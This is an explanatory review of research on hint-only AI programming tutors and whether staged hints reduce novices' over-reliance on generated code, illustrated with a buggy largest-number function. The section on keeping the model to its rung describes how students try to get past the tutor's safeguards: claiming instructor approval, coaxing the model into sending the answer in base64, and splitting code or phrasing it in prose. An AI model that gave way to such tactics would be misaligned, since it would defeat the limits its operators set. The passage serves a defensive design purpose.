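# Do AI Tutors That Give Staged Hints Instead of Solutions Reduce Novice Programmers' Over-Reliance on Generated Code?

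## The problem: working code without learning

An AI programming tutor is a chatbot that helps students with programming exercises. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text and code that can answer questions and write working code on request. A school can give students an ordinary LLM, which writes the full solution when asked (unrestricted AI), or set the LLM up to help without giving the complete solution (a hint-only tutor). Many hint-only tutors follow a hint ladder, a fixed order of hints from least to most revealing. The ladder in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) has eight steps, from a word of encouragement to the full program, with a cap on how far up the ladder the tutor may go.

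People build hint-only tutors because they worry that a beginner who can get a finished program just by asking may hand in working code every week and still not learn to program.

### What a first course asks of students

A first programming course consists mostly of small exercises. The student writes a short function (a named piece of code that does one job, such as finding the largest number in a list) and runs it. If it fails, the student reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again. Teachers often supply tests, which call the function with known inputs and compare its output with the right answers.

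Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming*, describe a fairly ordinary Python course at a Japanese national university. It has 14 lessons, each half lecture and half practice, and 57 exercises that the university's learning platform checks automatically. About 90% of the students called themselves beginners. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, studied a University of Hamburg course for 500 to 700 students a year. Students there can submit code to the weekly quiz as often as they like without penalty, and they see any error or failed test at once.

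Beginners are asked to write a function that finds the largest number so that they will plan it, get it wrong and work out why. Until recently, a correct submission was reasonable evidence that they had done this, although a friend might have helped.

LLMs have removed most of that evidence. Rahe and Maalej gave the Hamburg assignments to two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that a student could probably pass remote homework with GPT-4 alone. The in-person part of the course, where tutors ask students to explain their code, would have stopped such a student. Models have improved much since then. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, reports that AI agents could do every assignment in an upper-level course, which now tests understanding through exams, video demonstrations and conversations with teaching assistants. An MIT committee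 has warned that AI can credibly complete almost any undergraduate assignment (Landymore, 2026, *MIT Warns That AI Can Now Credibly Complete Pretty Much Any Undergrad*).

In the Japanese course, the share of surveyed students who said they actively used generative AI rose from 36.8% in 2023 to 91.7% in 2025.

### Pasting, and the trial-and-error loop

Pasting in generated code is one of the two habits that worry teachers most. In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 14 students from introductory courses work on three tasks while thinking aloud, using any resources they liked. One task was a countdown timer that prints a number every second. The only new thing in it was a pause command, which the courses had not taught. A student who pasted in the LLM's version said afterwards, "I do not know what thread::sleep_for means," referring to that command.

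Eleven of the 14 students asked for a full solution at least once, often by pasting in the assignment text without a question. The proportion is probably higher than in a whole class, because the researchers recruited only students who already used LLMs for coursework. The students asked for solutions on unfamiliar material, where beginners have the most to learn, but nobody asked the LLM to write code for the familiar task of finding the largest of several numbers.

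Novices don't always paste generated code out of laziness. One novice in *The Widening Gap* (2024) first tried to copy the structure of ChatGPT's program by hand, but put the pieces in the wrong places and got a program that never stopped running. The novice then deleted everything and pasted in ChatGPT's code. Unrestricted AI can also give a complete solution to a student who does not want one. A participant observed by Hak and colleagues wrote "do not give me the answer but teach me how to do it" and received complete code anyway.

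The other habit is the trial-and-error loop. A student runs some code, copies the error message from a failed test into the chatbot, pastes in the suggested fix, and repeats this until the tests pass. Rahe and Maalej recorded this in late 2023 with 37 Hamburg students, whose main task was to make a given piece of Java code fail with a particular error. They chose the task because GPT-3.5, the model behind the chatbot, could not reliably solve it. Only 8.8% of its 80 attempts were correct.

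Of the 37 students, 23 used the chatbot, and 17 of those asked it outright for a solution at least once. The most common type of message was a request for a fix, along the lines of "I tried your solution but I got this error" with the error pasted in. Two students each sent 13 such requests. When students resubmitted after consulting the chatbot, 54.3% of the new versions were generated code with no meaningful change. Students sent only two messages asking why a generated answer was wrong.

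A task chosen so that the chatbot will fail produces more looping than an ordinary exercise. With current models the loop is probably shorter, because the first answer is more often right. This is not reassuring, because a student can then finish without even reading an error message.

Long before LLMs, researchers distinguished executive help-seeking, which is asking for the answer to get the task done, from instrumental help-seeking, which is asking for enough help to do it oneself. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2025) gives "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" as an example of the executive kind. A student who asks how = differs from == is seeking instrumental help, because the student still has to write the line.

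### What over-reliance means

A single executive request, meaning a request for a finished solution, does little harm. In a programming course, over-reliance means that a student uses AI output in place of their own work so much that they do not practise, or do not acquire, the skill the course teaches.

Over-reliance also has an older meaning. In research on automated advice, it means accepting the machine's output even when it is wrong, as *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) explains. Researchers can test for it by planting errors. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students solved programming problems with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes misleading. By this definition, a student who pastes in a correct program every week is not over-relying, because the advice was good. Better models therefore reduce over-reliance in this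 sense but may well increase the kind that concerns teachers.

The teachers' sense reflects a distinction between assisted performance, which is how well a student does with the AI, and learning, which is what the student can do afterwards without it. Learning is usually measured with an unassisted test, taken without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that the test should also cover retention over time and transfer to new problems. AI can improve assisted performance while harming learning. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), for example, coding agents raised users' accuracy on a first task but harmed their understanding of the code.

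Assisted performance can be misleading on its own. In *TutorTrace*, Barron, Tang and colleagues (2026) logged students' keystrokes, test runs and questions to an AI tutor during a single timed exercise in two Python courses at Virginia Tech. Of the 31 students who asked the tutor for help before typing or running anything, 97% finished the exercise. Of the 21 who tried for longer, with several failed runs, before asking, 67% finished. The students took no unassisted test, so we can't tell from the completion rates which group learned more. Some of those who asked first may have been able to write the program without help.

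### How researchers measure it

The most direct way to measure reliance is to count requests for solutions. The tutor in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) has a "See Solution" button and records each press. Barron and colleagues sorted typed questions into "guided" questions, where the student names a specific need, and "dependent" questions, where the student leaves the AI to find the problem or the next step. Among students who asked before trying anything, 96.7% of questions were dependent.

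Requests don't show what the student did with the reply, so other researchers look at the code itself. They log copy-and-paste events or measure how closely a submission matches what the chatbot wrote. Barron and colleagues also found that in 46% of the gaps between one question and the next, the student neither edited nor ran any code. Their tutor was set up to begin with guiding questions and hints, so students can rely too much on hints as well. But a student who reads an explanation and asks a sensible follow-up question also leaves a gap with no editing. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) counts that kind of clarifying question as active use of the reply, whereas the gap measure would count it as a sign of over-reliance.

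Unassisted test scores come closest to measuring what teachers care about, but a low score can have many causes besides over-reliance.

Researchers also ask students directly. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025), about 15% of students in a first course said midway through that Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was getting in the way of learning the fundamentals. Such answers show how students feel about their reliance, but they are a much less dependable record of what students do. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) warns that students may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. Among the 14 students Hak and colleagues watched, many described the LLM as a last resort, but screen recordings showed most of them turning to it straight after an error message.

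Finally, researchers can look at what students do once unrestricted tools are available again. This matters for hint-only tutors because courses don't control which tools students use at home. *AI Literacy over Tool Design* (Azimi, 2026) reports a seven-week pilot in which some master's students could use only a tutor with a limited number of hints per session during lab classes. Some of them said that later, at home with unrestricted AI, they found themselves wondering whether a question was worth a hint. This is encouraging, but it again relies on students' own accounts.

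These measures can disagree even when each is accurate. Jin and colleagues gave web programming students a 20-minute activity with a chatbot and tested them before and after. In 44% of the exchanges, the student asked passively, for example by pasting in the instructions, and then used the reply unchanged. How often a student did this had no detectable relation to the final test score. Students who more often asked a specific question and then used the reply unchanged tended to score lower. This odd pattern is weak evidence because the test had ten multiple-choice questions, the same ones both times, and the average final score was 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences to appear.

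The tool can also distort the measure. If a tutor refuses to write solutions, students will paste almost none from it, even if they want to, and its logs don't show whether they use another chatbot. Jin and colleagues had to drop the chat logs of 11 students who had pasted in code from somewhere else, presumably a general chatbot. These may well have been among the most reliant students in the class. A fall in requests or pasting inside a hint-only tutor is therefore weak evidence of less over-reliance unless other evidence, such as an unassisted test, supports it.

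### Trials, observational studies and effect sizes

In an observational study of a class of 18 Dutch high school students, Valle Torre and colleagues found that those who sent the chatbot more questions did worse on the midterm exam. Students chose how much to ask, so the cause is unclear. The chatbot might have harmed them, or weaker students might equally have needed more help. After the researchers accounted for prior programming experience, the link was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly produce a link of that size. They read this as a sign that struggling students ask more, but with only 18 students, the result does not rule out some harm as well.

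A randomized trial addresses this problem by assigning tools to students at random. Strong and weak students are then spread across the groups by chance, so a large difference in later scores is very likely due to the tool. As Fan points out, a trial identifies the effect of being assigned a tool. It does not by itself show how students used the tool, because a student can click through hints as passively as through solutions.

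Researchers usually express the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much students' scores vary. The result is commonly called Cohen's d. For example, if students with a hint-only tutor average 66 out of 100 on an unassisted test, students with unrestricted AI average 60, and the SD is 20 points, the difference is 6/20, or 0.3 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the hint-only group would beat about 62% of the other group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, and a minus sign means the group with the tool did worse.

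A trial needs roughly 175 students in each group to have about a four in five chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 SD. Azimi compared 16 students with 17 and found equal assignment scores, but the margin of error was about 0.7 SD either way, so the tutor could have helped or harmed students quite a lot without the comparison showing it.

The case for hint-only tutors therefore depends on whether students who use them rely less on AI, including when unrestricted AI is available, and whether they learn at least as much as they otherwise would, as measured by an unassisted test. The first does not guarantee the second. When Valle Torre and colleagues taught their class the difference between executive and instrumental questions, the share of executive questions fell sharply, but the average exam grade rose only from 7.28 to 7.56, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a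 group of that size.

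## How a staged-hint tutor works

The first hint-only tutors did not stage their hints and applied the same ban on solution code to every request. Designers later added stages to control how much a tutor reveals and when.

### CodeHelp and CodeAid

CodeHelp (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) gives students a web form with separate boxes for the programming language, the code, any error message and the question. One prompt checks whether the student has given enough information. Another asks the LLM to explain the problem without writing code. The models of the time tended to write the solution anyway, so CodeHelp generates two replies and keeps the one that better follows this instruction. If that reply still contains a block of code, a third prompt has a model rewrite it in words. Teachers can also list features that replies should avoid, such as Python's built-in `sum` when students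 are supposed to add up a list with a loop.

CodeHelp handles each request separately, without follow-up questions, because its designers thought an LLM was more likely to make mistakes as a conversation grows. The tool therefore can't begin with a vague hint and become more specific, and how much it reveals varies from one request to the next. In *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education* (2024), Denny, MacNeil and colleagues had students at the University of Auckland try it on three sample problems. When a student asked for a function that tests for prime numbers, CodeHelp outlined the method in numbered steps. When a student pasted in faulty code and wrote only "it contains a bug", the reply followed the rule against code blocks but gave away the whole answer by explaining that the inner loop should start from i + 1 instead of i.

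Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024) tried out CodeAid in a C course of about 700 students. CodeAid answers general questions, answers questions about a piece of code, explains code, and helps students fix and write code. To help fix a program, the LLM first writes a corrected version, which the student never sees, and then explains what it changed. Writing the solution first made the suggestions noticeably more accurate.

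Halfway through the semester, students said the replies were too brief and did not point to specific lines. The team then had CodeAid compare the student's program with the hidden solution line by line and highlight each line to change, remove or add, with an explanation. They also added pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language, to most of CodeAid's functions. One prompt generates real code and another turns it into pseudocode, which is all the student sees.

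*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of earlier tutors and classifies CodeHelp and CodeAid as tools that withhold the answer but don't give more help after a student fails or less after a student succeeds. The same is true of Iris, which withholds implementation steps as well as code. Later designs still withhold solution code in most replies, but they vary the amount of help and check replies more strictly.

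### Eight rungs for one bug

The ladder in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* numbers its rungs from H0 to H7. Suppose that a beginner has written this Python function to return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For the list 3, 8, 5 it correctly returns 8. For −5, −2, −9 it returns 0, which is not in the list. No negative number is greater than 0, so `best` never changes. The usual fix is to start `best` at the first number in the list, `numbers[0]` in Python.

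The table applies the ladder to this bug, with invented hints.

| Rung | What the tutor may give | A hint for this bug |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement, with nothing new | Your loop is a good start. Keep going. |
| H1 | The problem, restated | The function should return the largest number in the list, whatever numbers the list contains. |
| H2 | A pointer to a concept, slide or definition | Look again at the slide on variables that keep a running result. |
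| H3 | A leading question about the next step | When the loop reaches −5, does the `if` line change `best`? |
| H4 | The approach in words, without code | Remember the largest number seen so far and compare each new number with it. Think about what you have seen before the loop starts. |
| H5 | A worked example on another problem | To find the name that comes first alphabetically, take the first name on the list as the best so far. Compare it with each of the others, and replace it whenever you meet an earlier one. |
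| H6 | Pseudocode with the key lines left blank | Set best to (blank). For each number in the list, if it is larger than best, set best to that number. Return best. |
| H7 | The full working program | The same function with `best = numbers[0]` in place of `best = 0`. |

The tutor writes no code on rungs H0 to H4 and more on each rung from H5 up. It reaches H7 only if the teacher turns on a setting that allows full solutions.

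The amount of help each hint level adds varies and depends on the exercise. At H5, the student has to notice that the first name on the list plays the same part as the first number, which may be the hardest step in the table. H6 provides most of the program but leaves blank the decision the student got wrong, so the student still has to work that out. In a longer program with several design decisions, H6 could give away far more.

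Debugging is hard to fit into any hint ladder because the answer may be a single word. During testing, the eight-rung tutor wrote no code on a low rung but told the student that they had written less-than-or-equal where they needed less-than. Its designer counted this as too much help and added a rule that, on low rungs, the tutor may point to the area of the problem and ask one leading question, but may not name the bug, the wrong symbol or the fix. Under that rule, "`best` should not start at 0" is too much help for H3, and CodeHelp's reply about i + 1 would also break it.

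Shorter ladders work on the same principle. Ferrara and Sami (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, describe a three-stage tutor for Java, Python and secure programming. The first stage, a conceptual reorientation, turns the student back to the underlying idea. The second, a procedural hint, suggests an approach or direction. The third is a partial worked example from a different context, which the student has to adapt. For the largest-number function, the tutor might first ask what `best` is supposed to stand for, then suggest checking how `best` gets its first value, and finally show part of the alphabetical-name example.

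These stages correspond roughly to H2, H4 and H5. There is no equivalent of H6 or H7, so a student who can't adapt the example has no further stage to move to. But a student who needs substantial help gets it in two steps, without first going through encouragement and a restatement of the problem.

The tutor in *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) has four levels of hints: two in plain language, then a worked example in code, then a bottom-out hint, which states the answer. Plain-language hints were often enough for students with a logic error, such as the one in the largest-number function. Students who needed the next step or the right syntax found the worked example more useful, because they did not have to translate an English description into code. For example, a student who knows that `best` should start at the first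 number, but not that this is written `numbers[0]` in Python, gets little from H0 to H4.

### Next-step and strategic hints

A hint ladder orders hints by how much they reveal, but hints also differ in what they are about. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes next-step hints, which help a student carry out a specific step, from strategic hints, which concern how to approach a problem. It treats bottom-out hints as a separate category.

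*Understanding Student Interaction with AI-Powered Next-Step Hints* (2025) defines a next-step hint more exactly for programming, as a single step the student can act on that brings the program closer to passing all its tests. For the largest-number function, a next-step hint would be "Change the line before the loop so that `best` starts with a number from the list." Because the function is one edit away from working, this hint is almost a bottom-out hint. In a half-written program that needs five more edits, a next-step hint would reveal only one of them.

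A strategic hint for the same bug could be: "Try lists that differ in kind, for example in length, in order and in the sign of the numbers. When one fails, go through the loop by hand and write down `best` after each number. Find the first value that is wrong." A student who follows this with −5, −2, −9 would produce something like this:

| Number the loop has just read | What `best` should be | What `best` is |
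|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −9 | −2 | 0 |

The first wrong value appears after the loop reads one number. The `if` line did not run, so the 0 must have been set before the loop, where only one line sets `best`. The student has found the bug without a hint that mentioned it. The same procedure, with different inputs, would also help with a function that counts vowels or removes duplicates.

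Research reviewed in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) finds that beginners tend to make superficial changes and rerun the program without a clear idea of what is wrong. A next-step hint gets such a student past the bug but does not change the habit. Tithi and colleagues similarly argue that next-step hints reduce the immediate effort and help students finish, but that students may learn what to do next without learning why. The hints can also encourage hint abuse, where a student requests one hint after another without engaging with any of them.

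People were writing out experts' procedures for others to follow before LLM tutors existed. LaToza, Arab and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit Programming Strategies*, gave 28 software developers a design task and a debugging task, and those who followed written strategies did better at both. But a beginner may find such a procedure hard to carry out. Tracing a loop by hand, for example, requires knowing what each line does, which the student may not have learned yet.

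A strategic hint doesn't fit neatly on the eight-rung ladder, which ranks hints by how much they reveal about the solution to the exercise. Because a strategic hint reveals almost nothing about the solution, it could be allowed even at a low rung, yet it could require more work from the student than any other hint on the ladder.

### What moves a student up

Under the simplest rule, students get a hint when they ask for one. *One Step at a Time* (2024) describes a next-step tutor for the JetBrains Academy plugin that follows this rule. When a student presses "Get Hint", an LLM lists the remaining steps, writes code for the next one and then writes a short explanation of the change. Ordinary code-analysis software keeps the code hint small and checks its quality. The student first sees the explanation and the place in the program that needs changing. The code is optional, and the student can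 accept or reject it. The rule doesn't require any effort from students, so one who accepted every code hint could put together much of the program without typing it.

Other tutors require some sign that the student has tried. The most detailed version is CoMeT, the tutor that Hou and colleagues built. CoMeT does not attach its ladder to the whole exercise. It attaches it to each decision on which the program depends. In an exercise about bus fares, one decision might be whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. In the largest-number function, the main decision is what `best` should be before the first comparison. CoMeT then proceeds as follows:

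1. It names the decision and points to where the student can find the answer, often by quoting the task or the student's own words.
2. If the student does not use that help, it asks the same question again with a specific hint that narrows it.
3. If that does not work either, it reasons through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks the student to carry the idea back.
4. After three unsuccessful rounds it settles that one decision itself, says why, and moves on. It gives up only that decision, not the whole program.

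CoMeT returns to the first level of help as soon as the student uses a hint. It counts requests for help and requests for code together, so a student who asks for help twice and then types "just write it" is on the third round. A simple factual question doesn't count as a round.

The hard part is deciding whether the student has used a hint. CoMeT first checks the student's messages and code against patterns that the researchers wrote for each decision. If the patterns are inconclusive, an LLM gives a one-word judgement, and if that is also unclear, CoMeT goes by the length of the student's message. Hou and colleagues chose to err on the student's side so that hints do not keep escalating for someone who is working. As a result, a student who writes a long but confused message may get less help when they need more. CoMeT also gives way on the current decision when a student says they are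 giving up, which is humane, but students can easily pretend to give up.

Barron and colleagues' tutor starts with questions, then gives a hint about the relevant concept, and offers pseudocode with blanks only after sustained effort without progress. Most tutors judge effort only from what the student types into the chat. Barron and colleagues point out that a student who has spent five minutes debugging may send exactly the same question as one who asks again immediately after the last reply. Logs of edits and test runs would let a tutor check effort directly.

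Some tutors don't wait for a question. Wang, Anand and Tan (2026), in *Guiding, Not Solving*, describe SHARP, a tutor for competitive programming that can show a hint in a banner when the student seems stuck. An LLM first divides the exercise into milestones, each with a short piece of reference code and its own tests. For the largest-number function, the milestones might be visiting every number, keeping the largest so far, and handling lists with only negative numbers. SHARP estimates which milestone a student has reached from two things: how closely the student's program resembles each piece of reference code, and how many of that milestone's tests it passes. It then works out the chance of showing a hint:

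P = 1 − exp(−λ × (time / T + attempts / A))

Here "time" and "attempts" count from the student's last progress, T and A are the averages for other students at the same milestone, and λ sets how readily the tutor gives a hint. If λ is 0.5 and other students average 4 minutes and 3 attempts, a student one minute in with no attempts yet has a 12% chance of getting a hint. The chance is 63% after 4 minutes and 3 failed attempts, and 86% after 8 minutes and 6 attempts. The formula can't distinguish a student who is slowly working out the answer from one who has stopped trying, because time passes in both cases.

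A tutor can limit help with a quota. In *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025) allowed five hints per question in an online data science course and let students choose which kind to request. They set the limit to prevent over-reliance and to make students think about what help they needed. A quota alone does not make the hints staged, since the fifth need not be more specific than the first. The limit also applies regardless of need, so a student who needs a sixth hint cannot get one.

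Finally, a tutor can estimate mastery, meaning how well the student already knows the material. The eight-rung tutor uses this estimate to set a ceiling, the highest rung it may use in its next reply. The ceiling is higher for students with lower mastery, so they can get more help, while stronger students have to struggle a little longer. If an exercise involves several skills, the tutor sets the ceiling based on the student's weakest one.

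This caused trouble with debugging, because strong students who sent in faulty code had ceilings so low that the tutor could say little that was useful about the bug. The designer therefore raised the ceiling to at least H4 whenever a student shows code and asks for help with it. For example, if a student who is good at loops has a ceiling of H2, sends the largest-number function and asks what is wrong, the tutor can now describe the approach in words but still can't write code. Merely demanding the solution does not change the ceiling.

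The estimate comes from short mastery exams inside the tutor. During an exam, the ceiling drops nearly to zero for the skills being tested. If a student got outside help on an exam, the estimate would be too high and the tutor would later offer that student too little help.

SHARP also estimates mastery. A small neural network uses the student's past milestones to predict how likely they are to succeed on each concept, and the LLM receives this estimate as background for writing the hint. The LLM determines how explicit the hint is, whereas in the eight-rung tutor a fixed rule sets the limit.

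### Planning hints, parallel examples and pseudocode

Some hint-only tutors don't give hints in stages. Phung and colleagues put three buttons below each question, for planning, debugging and optimization hints. For the largest-number function, a planning hint might prompt the student to think about what to remember while going through the list. A debugging hint would address the wrong starting value. Once the function works, an optimization hint might point out that the loop now compares the first number with itself.

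The system uses different inputs for each kind of hint. For a debugging hint, it runs the student's program to get the faulty output and has an LLM write a repaired version. It then uses both to generate a hidden explanation and a hint about a single bug. For a planning hint, it leaves out the repaired program so that the hint is about the steps of the solution, not the errors. For an optimization hint, it replaces the repaired program with a faster one.

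The published examples show how much a hint can contain even when phrased as a question. One student said they had converted a column to true-or-false values and couldn't see the mistake. The tutor responded with a debugging hint, asking whether they had considered using the original values. Another student asked how to start, and the planning hint listed the steps in order, including the name of the Python function for the final calculation. In the field study, students rated planning hints more highly than debugging hints.

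*Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a system that offers the same three kinds of hint. If an AI hint doesn't help, the student can pass the problem on to a human instructor, who answers later. An instructor can work out what a particular student has misunderstood, but a system like this only scales if few students use the option.

*CodeExemplar* (Ma and Konomi, 2026) replaces hints with parallel examples. It describes a button that produces a similar exercise with working code and a short explanation. Ma and Konomi sort possible examples by whether they share the reasoning of the student's task and whether they look like it on the surface.

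- A near example shares both. For the largest-number function, this would be a function that returns the smallest number in a list. A student could copy it and change one symbol.
- A far example shares the reasoning but looks different, like the search for the alphabetically first name. CodeExemplar aims for this kind, because there is little to copy.
- A misleading example looks similar but needs different reasoning. A function that adds up a list has the same loop and starts with `total = 0`. Starting at 0 is correct there, so the example could convince the student that `best = 0` is fine.

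Examples that share neither property are of little use. Choosing a good example is harder than it sounds because the one that looks most familiar may teach the student the bug.

Students who tried the examples worried that these might appear too quickly and leave less time to think, and suggested delaying them or limiting their number. One instructor wanted the tool to explain how the two exercises are related. Another noted that students may understand the overall structure and still fail on a small detail, and wanted the tool to consider the student's own faulty code. In the largest-number function, for example, the structure is already right, so a student could study a good parallel example, recognise the loop and still miss the mistake on the line above it.

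Pseudocode is the remaining common substitute for a solution, and CodeAid uses it heavily. How much work it leaves for the student depends on the programming language. In CodeAid's C course, students still had to deal with memory and unfamiliar library functions after reading the pseudocode. Python already reads much like pseudocode, so complete pseudocode for a six-line Python function is nearly the answer. The blanks at H6 are meant to leave the student some of the work.

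### Keeping the model to its rung

The LLMs behind these tutors could write the whole program, so the tutor has to limit how much each reply reveals. The usual first step is an instruction in the prompt. CodeAid also adds sample questions and answers to its prompts so that the LLM copies their form. SYNAPSE combines replies from several companies' models. Ferrara and Sami describe its hint policy as a rule of the software that coordinates the models, not of any single model, but in practice the main explanation still comes from one LLM with a policy written into its prompt. Whether such instructions hold when a student tries to get around them needs testing.

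Designers therefore add checks outside the prompt. The eight-rung tutor has the most elaborate set, and a request passes through them in this order:

1. Ordinary software, with no LLM in it, sets the ceiling from the student's record. It never reads what the student types. A student can claim that a teaching assistant has approved the full solution, but the claim has no way of reaching the part that sets the limit.
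2. The LLM receives the ceiling as an instruction and drafts a reply.
3. A detector scans the draft for solution code. It is a fixed set of rules and not an LLM, so nobody can talk it into an exception. Normally it lets through short snippets and outlines with blanks. When the ceiling allows no code, it removes even the first line of a function.
4. If the request is risky, for instance because it involves code while the ceiling forbids it, a second LLM judges the draft. This judge receives the ceiling, the draft and the course material behind it, but not the student's message, so pleading cannot influence it either. It can accept the draft, ask for a revision or block it.
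5. If a revised draft still contains forbidden code, the student gets a ready-made pointer instead.

The detector also looks for disguised code. In one logged conversation, somebody persuaded the model to send the answer in base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of letters and digits. Some leaks still get past the detector, including code split across several blocks, code in another programming language and answers in plain prose. For example, the sentence "Start `best` at the first number in the list" contains no code, so only the judge could catch it.

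It seems to help to have separate components choose how much help to give and verify the reply, as the tutor in *EduGuard* (2026) does. When its developers removed the first component, the tutor leaked answers substantially more often, and when they removed the verifier, made-up claims nearly doubled. Having the LLM check its own replies worked less well than using a separate verifier. However, the verifier's strictest setting rejected too many good replies.

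The eight-rung tutor's designer also treats blocking an honest question as a failure, and has the judge revise replies rather than block them where possible. No detector or judge can stop a student who keeps getting refusals from pasting the exercise into an ordinary chatbot. The designer accepts this and aims only to make the tutor the easiest place to get help.

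## Why withholding should help: learning theory and older tutoring systems

The argument for withholding solutions has three premises:

1. Students build a skill by making an effort at the point where they are stuck.
2. A full solution removes that effort.
3. A graded hint removes only as much of the effort as the student can't manage.

Researchers were testing these ideas long before LLMs, mostly with intelligent tutoring systems. These programs set exercises, check the student's work and offer hints. Experts write the hints in advance, or software derives them from earlier students' solutions.

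### Effort has to succeed

Much of this research draws on ACT-R, a theory of how people acquire skills. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Programming Hints* (Marwan, Williams and Price, 2019) summarises its main distinction, between declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is what a person can state, such as what a variable is. Procedural knowledge is knowing how and when to carry out a step, such as creating a variable, and people build it by using it repeatedly on problems. A student practises such a step by working out that `best` must start with a number from the list, but not by pasting in `best = numbers[0]`.

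Sale and Muldner, in *Learning with an algebra computer tutor*, review studies that support the premise that withholding solutions helps students learn. Human tutors responded to mistakes more often by giving the answer than by prompting the student for it, but students learned more from prompting. In two other experiments, students using a tutoring system learned more when the example beside a problem was less similar to it. CodeExemplar's far examples are based on the same idea.

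But the premise holds only for effort that can end in success, and beginners often need help to get there. Marwan and colleagues point out that under ACT-R, an unsuccessful search for the answer is unlikely to teach anything. A student who tries five starting values for `best` and then gives up has practised very little. Tithi and colleagues describe an experiment with a tutor for logic proofs in which students who could get next-step hints completed significantly more proofs and were less likely to drop out.

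### Scaffolding and the assistance dilemma

Teachers call this kind of temporary help scaffolding. It lets learners do something they could not yet do alone, and the tutor withdraws it, or "fades" it, as they improve. A hint ladder is scaffolding within one exercise. The eight-rung tutor also fades its help across exercises by lowering the highest rung a student can reach as the student's estimated mastery rises.

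Scaffolding can call for immediate help as well as for making students wait. Marwan and Price, in *iSnap*, describe the theory of contingent tutoring, which holds that help should depend on what the learner needs at that moment. A contingent tutor helps immediately when a learner seems to be in trouble and holds back only while the learner is doing well. A tutor that makes every student start with encouragement and a restatement of the problem follows the part of this theory about holding back, but not the part about helping struggling students immediately.

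It is hard to know which students are in trouble. Too much help takes away the practice and too little leaves the student stuck, a problem researchers call the assistance dilemma. *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the learning-research centre LearnLab, describes it as a central point of dispute between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery. LearnLab thinks neither side will win, because the best level of help depends on the teaching goal and on what the student already knows.

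Tithi and colleagues report that in the logic tutor, "waypoints", hints that point several steps ahead, made students with more prior knowledge more efficient but slightly increased the mental load on weaker students. In the largest-number exercise, a student who understands loops may need only the question about −5, but a student who has never traced a loop can't use that question, however long the tutor waits.

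Students can't always resolve the dilemma on their own. Some abuse hints, and others avoid help even when they need it. In the data science course that Phung and colleagues studied, students asked for more debugging hints on harder questions but not more planning hints, although mistakes on hard questions tend to start in planning.

### The case for showing the solution

The opposing theory starts from the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. A beginner searching for a solution has to keep track of the goal, the error message, the syntax and the last thing they tried, which leaves little capacity for noticing why a correct program works. A worked example, a problem shown with its full solution, removes the need to search. On this view, a beginner might learn more from reading a correct function for finding the largest number line by line than from ten minutes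 of hints about a broken one.

The advantage of worked examples is clearest when they are compared with solving problems without help. Compared with solving problems with a computer tutor, they have tended to save time without raising scores. Saving time is still an advantage, since a student who learns the same amount in less time can do more exercises.

A study of an LLM tutor also gives some support for this theory. *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* tested 12 novices before and after they used the tutor's four levels of hints. Everyone who improved did so after reading one of the two kinds of hint that contain code. Three quarters of them needed only the worked example, and the rest went on to the bottom-out hint. The test questions were the same both times, so some of the improvement may come from remembering a particular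 line.

All of this assumes that students study the solution, which they often don't. Sale and Muldner cite research in which students with worked examples beside them commonly copied instead of trying to produce the solution and so missed chances to learn. Whether students learn from a solution seems to depend on self-explanation, in which they put into their own words why a step is there. Marwan and colleagues add that students rarely do this unless prompted.

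Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, looked in the logs of a geometry tutor for signs that students used the last hint as a worked example. That hint gave the answer, so the student only had to type it. They estimated how long each student thought about the hint before and after entering the answer. For example, suppose a student enters the answer 8 seconds after seeing the hint, needs 1 second to type it, and then takes 3 seconds longer than usual on the next step. The estimate is 7 + 3 = 10 seconds.

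Among 18 students, this thinking time had a correlation of about 0.5 with how much they learned, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. In a second group of 19, who also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, the correlation was 0.41. Total time on the tutor was much more weakly correlated with learning, at 0.23 in the group of 18. Thinking time was almost unrelated to pre-test scores, so it did not just reflect what students already knew. But students who spent more time thinking may have been more careful, and careful students would have learned more anyway.

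If Shih and colleagues are right, a student given a full solution can still make the effort afterwards, by working out why it is correct. The second premise therefore holds only for students who paste the solution and move on.

### Gaming the system

Students can be passive with hints too. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) used the term "gaming the system" for getting right answers by exploiting the software's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. One form is hint abuse (also called help abuse), in which students keep asking for hints until the tutor gives the answer. Another is entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until the tutor accepts one.

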